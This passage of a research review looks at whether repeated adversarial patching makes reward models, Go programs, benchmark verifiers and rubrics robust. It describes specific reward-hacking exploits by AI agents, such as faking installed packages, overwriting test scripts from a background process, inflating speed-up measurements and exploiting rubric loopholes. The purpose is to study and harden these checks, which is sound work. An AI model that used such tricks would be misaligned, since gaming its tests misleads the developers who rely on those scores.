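| Injuries missed in ordinary test examples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless test examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Patching doubled the effort an attack required and left performance on ordinary examples unchanged. It didn't reduce the number of injuries missed in ordinary use, but that number was already so low that even a test set of 100,000 examples could hardly have shown an improvement.

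The remaining failures also seemed milder. One of the worst found before patching revealed that a character had lost a hand, while one of the worst found afterwards only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers with the same tool and different tactics, they found more blatant failures, so the contractors' examples had made the classifiers look safer than they were.

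The examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of these failures had been there from the start. Patching had removed some weaknesses and left others, but there was little sign of displacement, in which patching creates new weaknesses.

If each further set of three rounds doubled the time from 26 minutes, a contractor with the tool would need over 40 hours to find each failure after seven more sets. Nobody has tested whether the doubling continues. Even 26 minutes is little protection against an automated attacker, which can make thousands of attempts in that time.

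### Nine rounds of Go

Go should be a favourable case for patching. The best programs are far stronger than any human, the rules allow only a limited set of moves, and the winner is never in dispute. Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger, and the attacker captures it.

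KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training, and the program gradually became immune to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained the attacker further against the patched program, the attacker won 47% of games. They thought that much more adversarial training might still make KataGo impractical to exploit.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that idea and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A Go program examines possible future positions before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64. The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each defended program and how many positions that program examined per move.

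| Defence | Attacker | Positions examined | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New, non-ring attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ninth attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 42% |
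| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | New attacker from an early starting point | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network architecture | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defence was part of KataGo's own training, which since December 2022 had started a small share of practice games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions based on the ring attack. The version that Tseng and colleagues tested had undergone more than twice as much of this training as the one in the earlier work. The original attacker never beat the defended program, but further training, with only 8% of the compute that had gone into the defence, raised its win rate to 92%. It won with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another attacker used a quite different strategy, making KataGo give away two stones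 for no reason and then run into a rule against repeating positions.

The second defence was a full patching loop. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Tseng and colleagues trained it until its results against that attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new defender. After nine rounds, the defender beat every attacker from earlier rounds in almost all games, provided it examined enough positions. The training did not cycle, probably because the defender's training data still included games from every earlier round.

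The defender was still not robust after nine rounds. The ninth attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's compute, won 42% of games even when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker from an early starting point, without access to any of the intermediate defenders. With less than 5% of the defender's compute, it won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. Both this attacker and a second new one failed when the defender examined more positions, so the nine rounds did provide some protection.

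All the attackers in the loop used some version of the ring, varying its size, its position and the stones inside it. These differences matter little to a human player. After training on a great many rings, the defender still hadn't learned the general rule, which amateurs pick up easily. In terms of the linear example of patching, it kept learning the details of each attack instead of the feature they shared.

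The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Tseng and colleagues trained this program from scratch, yet the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it without any training against it. After further training, the attacker won 78%. The weakness therefore isn't specific to one architecture. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play training, since a program that plays only against its own style may never explore the positions the attacker exploits.

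In the nine-round experiment, the attackers in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against their defenders, but the ninth attacker beat all the defenders, including those three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A developer who stopped as soon as an attack failed, as Adv-RM does, might have stopped at round five and declared the program robust.

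The ninth attacker's wins over the old defenders also match what Ziegler and colleagues found with stories. The weaknesses it exploited had existed throughout, and patching had not created them. In both experiments, the loop was slowly working through a large number of existing failures. This is better than endless displacement, but it helps only if there are few failures or each patch fixes a large share of them.

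Finding the failures also took by far the most compute. The attackers in the nine rounds used 18 times as much as the defenders' retraining, and in Adv-RM the ratio is 6 to 1. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for attack methods that need less compute, so that the defender can train on many more kinds of attack. They also suggest updating a defender while attackers are still learning to beat it, so that the attackers never face a fixed target.

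### How far the comparison holds

Image attacks differ from reward model exploits in two ways. The image attacker can make only small changes, so the defender knows the full set of attacks in advance. A small change also should not alter the correct label, so the changed image needs no new label. An exploit can be any text, and people may disagree about whether it is bad. We therefore cannot use the CIFAR-10 figures, including the 90% ceiling, to estimate how robust a reward model can become. Reward models also have no equivalent of the guarantee in the min-max formula, which covers every change in a set defined in advance.

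Both differences make patching harder for reward models. If networks trained on nearly perfect labels can't fully withstand small input changes, patching is unlikely to make a reward model accurate on all possible text. The Go results are stronger evidence because the attacker can play any legal move. The outcome of a game is also never in doubt, so mistaken labels cannot explain why nine rounds of patching were not enough.

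However, reward models have some advantages over Go programs. The Go attackers trained only to win and could query the defender's network while choosing each move. A policy trained against a reward model usually sees only scores, and a KL penalty keeps it close to a starting model that mostly writes sensible answers. The nine-round defender might have done much better against opponents who had to play like normal humans. A Go program must also move in every position, however strange, whereas a reward model can give unfamiliar answers a low score. But it can't do this as freely as Ziegler and colleagues' filter, which could reject a quarter of harmless continuations because another one was always available.

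Reward models also usually start from language models trained on a wide range of text, so they may already represent the general idea behind a family of exploits, which could make each patch cover more exploits. KataGo apparently had no such general representation of a ring of stones. But large language models are not robust in general, and Tseng and colleagues list them with Go programs and image classifiers among the systems that still fail badly on adversarial inputs.

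These differences matter least for the lessons about testing. In images and Go, defenders quickly learned to beat a fixed attack and then lost to a stronger or newly trained one. The same thing happened to Zhao and colleagues' patched judge. A reward model's record against old exploits, or against an attacker that has stopped improving, is therefore weak evidence of robustness in any setting. The effort needed to find a new successful attack is more informative. It doubled in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment and rose in Go, though neither system became safe.

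Few experiments with language models measure how much compute a successful new attack takes. Bukharin and colleagues gave each retrained attacker about the same budget, and Beigi and colleagues tested their frozen auditor only with ordinary policies, not with a new Hacker. An equivalent of the Go test would be to train several new attackers, from different starting points, against the final reward model or auditor, increase their budgets until one succeeded, and report how much compute that took.

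## Repeated patching of tests, rubrics and written rules

For coding and computer tasks, the reward often comes from a verifier, such as a test suite or a grading script, instead of a neural network. For open-ended questions, it may come from a written rubric. Developers patch these by editing the code or the text. This kind of patching is useful to study because anyone can read a patch and see whether it blocks one exploit or fixes the weakness behind it. It is also easier to repeat because the scorer needs no retraining, and one experiment ran for 100 rounds.

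Explicit verifiers have several advantages that learned reward models lack. A programmer can block a whole class of exploits, for example by moving a timer to a process that the submitted code can't reach. Reward model developers mostly have to supply examples and hope that training generalises from them. A test stays in force until someone edits it, whereas later training can undo a patch to a reward model. When the answer is a program, running it often settles whether an exploit is real. One advantage of learned reward models is that a patch can also lower the scores of answers similar to those it targets.

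### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, studied benchmarks in which an AI agent works at a command line and a script checks the result. They told three frontier models to cheat on 1,968 tasks without showing them the scripts. The models found exploits in 323 tasks (16%), and many of these had several. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, others started a dummy process under the expected name, and others replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that prints the three expected ones. Patching one of these exploits leaves the other two open.

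Their patching loop gives language models three roles.

1. The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round, and later attempts can draw on summaries of the earlier failures.
2. The fixer studies a successful attack and edits the verifier to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

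The loop ends when all three attacks in a round fail, or after ten rounds. The loop includes the solver because a fixer could otherwise stop every exploit by making the verifier reject almost everything.

Zhong and colleagues made two additions to find more exploits. The first lets the hacker read the verifier's code, to compensate for the hacker being weaker than future models. This access helped on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU programs. Its verifier calculates the speed-up by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the submission. A hacker that had read this formula slowed down the reference program and got a reported speed-up of 93,862. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this exploit.

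The second addition is a shared store of patches. Fixers contribute patches that aren't specific to one task, and fixers working on other tasks copy them. This suits KernelBench because all 100 tasks in the experiment use the same checking code. The final verifier for the task that Zhong and colleagues evaluated contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

### Zero successful attacks on KernelBench

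Gemini 3 Flash served as both the hacker and the fixer. To test the result, Zhong and colleagues collected attacks from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, 133 guided by publicly documented exploits and 49 with no hints. They also collected honest solutions, then scored the same submissions against successive versions of the verifier.

| Version of the verifier | Documented exploits that worked | Unhinted attacks that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
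|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Round 8, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final round, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Final round, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jump back to 61% in round 5 seems to come from relaxing two patches, rather than from displacement, where a new patch reopens an old vulnerability. Zhong and colleagues relaxed the two patches after the run to let honest work through. The row below shows the loop's own verifier, which blocked every unhinted attack in round 5 but also rejected every honest solution. In that round the verifier apparently still depended on the two patches to stop the attacks, and by round 8 other patches stopped them instead. Unhinted attacks by a second model,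 Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 2% of the time in both rounds 2 and 5, with no rebound.

The loop accepted the faulty patches because Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver on KernelBench with a fixed reference solution to save compute. Honest solvers normally submit custom GPU code through a standard PyTorch function, which the reference never calls. A patch that stopped submissions from inspecting the running verifier also disabled this function. The reference still passed, so the loop kept the patch.

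In round 11, a fixer happened to try a solution that used the function, saw it fail and narrowed the patch. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Opus's, because a second patch broke a way of calling a GPU library that Opus preferred. Later rounds copied the broad version of the first patch back from the shared store, and acceptance returned to zero. Showing a language model one failing honest solution and asking for the smallest edit that would let it pass finally worked. The attack success rate was 0% throughout, so developers who tracked only that rate would have missed the problem.

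The hacker inside the loop, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after 14 rounds, some of which only copied shared patches. So even after the relaxation, 0% doesn't mean that the exploits had run out. The test attacks also never adapted to the patches. Zhong and colleagues argue that this is fair, because an attacker that can't see the verifier and gets no feedback would submit the same thing whichever version it faced. That holds for a benchmark, but in reinforcement learning the policy gets a score for every attempt and can learn from it.

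A verifier may not be robust just because the loop stops early. In a weaker version of the loop, the hacker had no access to the code or shared patches. It stopped attacking after two rounds, and the loop classified the verifier as robust. Opus 4.7's unhinted attacks on this verifier still succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before any patching. Adv-RM also stopped after two rounds, when its own attacker failed.

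### More varied tasks

Terminal Bench, the other benchmark in the experiment, covers many kinds of command-line work, and its tasks share much less checking code. Here a language model did act as the solver. Patching had these effects on Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts over 77 tasks.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unhinted attacks that worked | 39% | 17% |
| Documented exploits that worked | 50% | 39% |
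| Honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% |

The documented exploits mostly sabotage programs that the verifier relies on. The most successful one leaves a background process running that waits for the test script to appear, then overwrites it. It worked 87% of the time before patching and 73% afterwards.

Honest solutions were lost because patches defined correctness too narrowly. In one task, where the agent has to debug a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compares gradients with a reference. The test stops agents from faking convergence, but it also rejects solutions that add regularisation, a legitimate change. The solver makes only one attempt per patch, so many such errors go undetected. A patch that rejects a tenth of honest solutions has a 90% chance of being accepted. If five patches each independently rejected a random tenth, only 59% of honest solutions would pass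 all five.

Patching cannot fix the verifier for some tasks. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the verifier cannot check whether the agent overwrote the file first.

### Isolating the verifier first

On Terminal Bench, an agent can sabotage the tests because they run on the machine where it has been working. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) removes this weakness before searching for exploits, by copying only the expected output files to a fresh machine and running the verifier there. A small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then runs the patching loop, in which the hacker can read the verifier's code. Each patch must pass a review, and the patched verifier must accept known good solutions and let a new honest attempt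 succeed.

The table gives results for 102 tasks, with the stronger Claude Opus 5 as both the attacker and the honest solver. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues tried a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks, with and without the checks on honest work.

| Verifier | Unhinted attacks | Documented exploits | Attacks by a model that has read the verifier | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
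| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Isolated, one repair with checks | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Isolated, one repair without checks | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Isolated, repeated repair with checks | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Isolation provided most of the protection against attackers who couldn't read the verifier, and it didn't harm honest work. It had little effect on attackers who could read the verifier, because they exploited whatever the tests failed to check in the output files. Repeated repair helped more against these attackers. It also worked better than a single repair against every kind of attack, which is good evidence that searching again after each patch finds exploits that a large batch of attacks on the first version misses.

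A policy in training is between the two kinds of attacker, because it usually can't read the verifier but may learn what the tests check over thousands of scored attempts. The 63% therefore suggests that many exploits remain, although the checks on honest work had largely kept patches from being too strict.

### Repairs that fail when someone runs them

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often proposed patches reject correct solutions to coding tasks. A language model wrote new tests to block known exploits, and Rajan ran each test on the task's known correct solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. The causes included wrong import paths and assertions that reversed the documented behavior. In a run without this check, a language model judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks had been repaired,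 but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

The search for exploits can also mislabel correct work. When the attacker hadn't seen the correct solution, 31% of the supposed exploits that passed the tests were identical to that solution apart from formatting. A patch against any of these would have made the verifier reject correct work. Developers can catch both mistakes in code by comparing programs and running them, but they can't check essays this way, so a reward model's patches may contain similar errors that nobody finds.

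Rajan also shows how much measured success rates depend on the attacker. On the same 49 tasks with the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 58%. Exploits can also remain after careful human repair. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Afterwards, brief attacks still broke 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One successful submission was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

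### Security fixes that attackers get around

Software vulnerabilities pose much the same problem as exploitable verifiers, since a patched program must reject malicious inputs and still accept legitimate ones. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a Java library for unpacking archives that let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. The 2016 fix was meant to keep files inside that folder, but it only checked whether the text of each file's path began with the text of the folder's path. The path of a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" also begins with the path of "target", so an attacker could still write there. More than nine years later, the developers closed the gap by adding a separator to the comparison.

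P2Patch automates the search for such gaps. One agent writes a working attack, and another patches the program until the attack fails. The first agent then looks for a different attack on the same vulnerability, for up to four rounds. Every attack that succeeds when run becomes a permanent test, and the final program must block them all.

The experiment covered 101 known vulnerabilities, and 99 runs got as far as attacking a patched program. In 41 of these (41%), the attacker got around a fix that had passed its own test. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this an upper bound on the number of distinct attacks, because some may be the same attack in a different encoding.

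| Round | Runs that reached it | Runs with a new successful attack | Share of runs that reached it | Share of all 99 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 15 | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 53% | 8% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% | 4% |

Only programs whose last fix had failed went on to the next round, so the later rounds contain the hardest cases, and the fourth column makes patching look less effective than it is. The fifth column may make patching look closer to finished than it is, because a run ended as soon as the attacker failed within its budget, and a better attacker might have continued.

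Separate tests that the agents never saw provide clearer evidence. Compared with a single repair, the loop raised the average share of attacks blocked from 78.1% to 84.7% among those the official fix blocks, and from 42.1% to 62.5% among those it misses. Most of the improvement came from the repeated attacks, and the rest from starting with one working attack. The patches therefore closed related holes as well as the ones the attacker had demonstrated. The loop cost an average of $2.09 per program, compared with $0.45 for a single repair.

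### Rubrics with new exploits after every repair

Rubrics are closer to what reward models do. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write medical questions and rubrics for grading the answers. Before a question was used for training, an attacker read its rubric and tried to write a useless answer that would still get a high score. The same model also wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The attacker won unless the honest answer scored at least 0.20 higher, and it won against nearly 99% of the original rubrics.

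The repair step generates new criteria and keeps only those that reward content in the honest answer but not in the exploit, or penalise errors in the exploit but not in the honest answer. The attacker then tries again. After at most two repairs, the question enters the training set, even if the attacker still wins. A language model also uses the exploits to revise the instructions for writing future questions and rubrics.

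During training, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%) after the first repair. This suggests some displacement, but the exploits also had a much smaller advantage after repair. In the repairs that Dai and colleagues adopted before training, the exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. Some of this fall comes from how they selected repairs. They adopted a repair only if a new attack achieved a smaller lead than the last one, so chance variation between attacks would produce some reduction even if the repair did nothing.

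The effect on training is better evidence. Dai and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model and tested it on medical tasks with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 0.424 when trained on the unrepaired rubrics, 0.506 when the questions and rubrics adapted during training, and 0.533 when the attacker was added. The whole system raised the score by 0.109, and the attacker contributed 0.027 of that. A scorer can evidently become more useful for training while it still has exploits that are easy to find.

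One repaired rubric concerned blood thinners for an 82-year-old. The exploiting answer gave the patient one point for age on a stroke-risk scale instead of two, and recommended a reduced dose without the information needed to justify it. The original rubric penalised neither error. After the repair, the average reward for the training model's answers to this question fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

Dai and colleagues sorted 12,147 exploits from medical, legal, financial and scientific questions. In a third of them, the answer met the rubric's criteria but also contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised. Another 29% depended on loose wording such as "mentions in some way". In 14%, the rubric itself was wrong or out of date, or required one of several acceptable conventions. At most 1% came from a missing requirement for good content, yet about four-fifths of the criteria that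 the repair step accepted added such requirements. This mismatch may be one reason new exploits keep appearing, since the ways an answer can be wrong are much harder to list than the main things it needs.

The repair step also has a limitation similar to Adv-RM's. If the honest answer and the exploit make the same mistake, no criterion about that mistake can separate them, so it goes unpenalized.

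### A hundred rounds of closing legal loopholes

The longest experiment is SocioHack, from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). It simulates rule systems such as tax law and airline ticketing. In 32 of its 72 environments, the researchers took a real regulation and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A policy model reads the rules and a scoring formula and writes a plan. A second language model works out what the plan would achieve and scores it. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a written rule against it, and later plans that break this rule receive no reward.

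In the standard ten-round runs, the policy rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, although nobody had asked it to look for any. Some patches also resembled real reforms. In the drug patent environment, the first matched a 2003 US law, later ones matched a 2013 court decision, and others resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

Liu and colleagues then extended five environments to 100 rounds.

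| Rule system | Distinct loopholes found | Round with the best score | Plans passing in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Most environments reached their best scores early, but loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Later loopholes often repeated an earlier trick in wording that complied with the new rules. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches addressed the visible way of scoring points and left the mechanism intact, much as the first archive fix addressed the text of a path. Making penalties up to 20 times as heavy delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the policy eventually found.

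They conclude that loopholes and patches evolve together without settling, but the last column of the table suggests that the loop may have been close to shutting the policy out. If passing means complying with all the accumulated rules, as the reward formula suggests, then by round 100 the policy could hardly write an acceptable plan in four of the five environments. However, SocioHack has no solver to check that an honest plan would still pass, so its patches could have become as over-strict as the raw ones on KernelBench. The later loopholes were also worth less on average, as expected if the most profitable ones were removed first. They may still matter if they are harder for people to notice, since a loop that removes only the obvious failures leaves the subtle ones.

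### Shared mechanisms and open-ended criteria

| Loop | What the patches change | Remaining exploits | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, KernelBench | One checker shared by all tasks | None of the fixed test attacks work, but a hacker with the code still succeeds | 98% accepted, after relaxing two patches |
| Zhong and colleagues, Terminal Bench | Mostly separate tests | 17% of unhinted attacks work | Acceptance falls by 11 points |
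| Zeng and colleagues | Separate tests on an isolated machine | 12% of unhinted attacks work, 63% with the code | Acceptance falls by 2 points |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | One vulnerability per program | New attacks in 4% of runs in the last round | Patches pass regression tests |
| Dai and colleagues | One rubric per question | New exploit in 84% of cases after one repair | Trained model improves |
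| Liu and colleagues | Written prohibitions | New loopholes over 100 rounds | Not measured |

One explanation for these differences is that the patching loop ends when many tasks share a narrow mechanism that developers can isolate, and continues when the criterion is open-ended language. The results of sharing patches support the first part of this explanation. On KernelBench, with hackers that couldn't read the code, sharing cut the success rate of Opus 4.7's unhinted attacks from 61% to 6%. On Terminal Bench, where the tasks have less in common, Gemini's unhinted success rate was 22.3% with sharing alone and 24.0% without it. The large drop that Zeng and colleagues got from isolation is also consistent with this explanation.

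The second half is less convincing. Terminal Bench verifiers and Java libraries are code, and attackers kept finding ways around their patches. Rules written in language also don't always lead to a long series of exploits. In 40 of SocioHack's environments, the designers wrote ordinary prose rules around planted loopholes, usually one per environment. Discovery levelled off much sooner there than with real regulations, which have many interacting weaknesses.

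A better explanation is that repeated patching succeeds when someone can state the whole requirement in terms the checker can observe. On KernelBench, the program must produce the right output and run quickly, and a well-isolated checker can measure both. The archive library was fixed once its code expressed a simple rule about folders. The file-overwriting task also has a clear rule, but the verifier can't observe whether the agent followed it. For medical advice, nobody can write down everything an answer must not get wrong. Shared code and isolation help mainly because they allow one complete statement of a requirement to cover many tasks.

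The comparison is rough because the experiments used different attackers, budgets and definitions of success. The KernelBench figures also come from a single task, matrix multiplication. Some documented exploits, such as returning all zeros where the correct output is always close to zero, depend on the mathematics of other tasks, and a patch to the shared timer wouldn't stop them.

The explanation suggests that developers could handle some exploits of a learned reward model with ordinary code. A program can check completely for empty answers, repeated prompts or citations to sources that don't exist, and reject them before the reward model scores anything. Developers would then patch the reward model only for judgments such as whether an argument is sound, where these experiments give the least reason to expect repeated patching to eliminate exploits.
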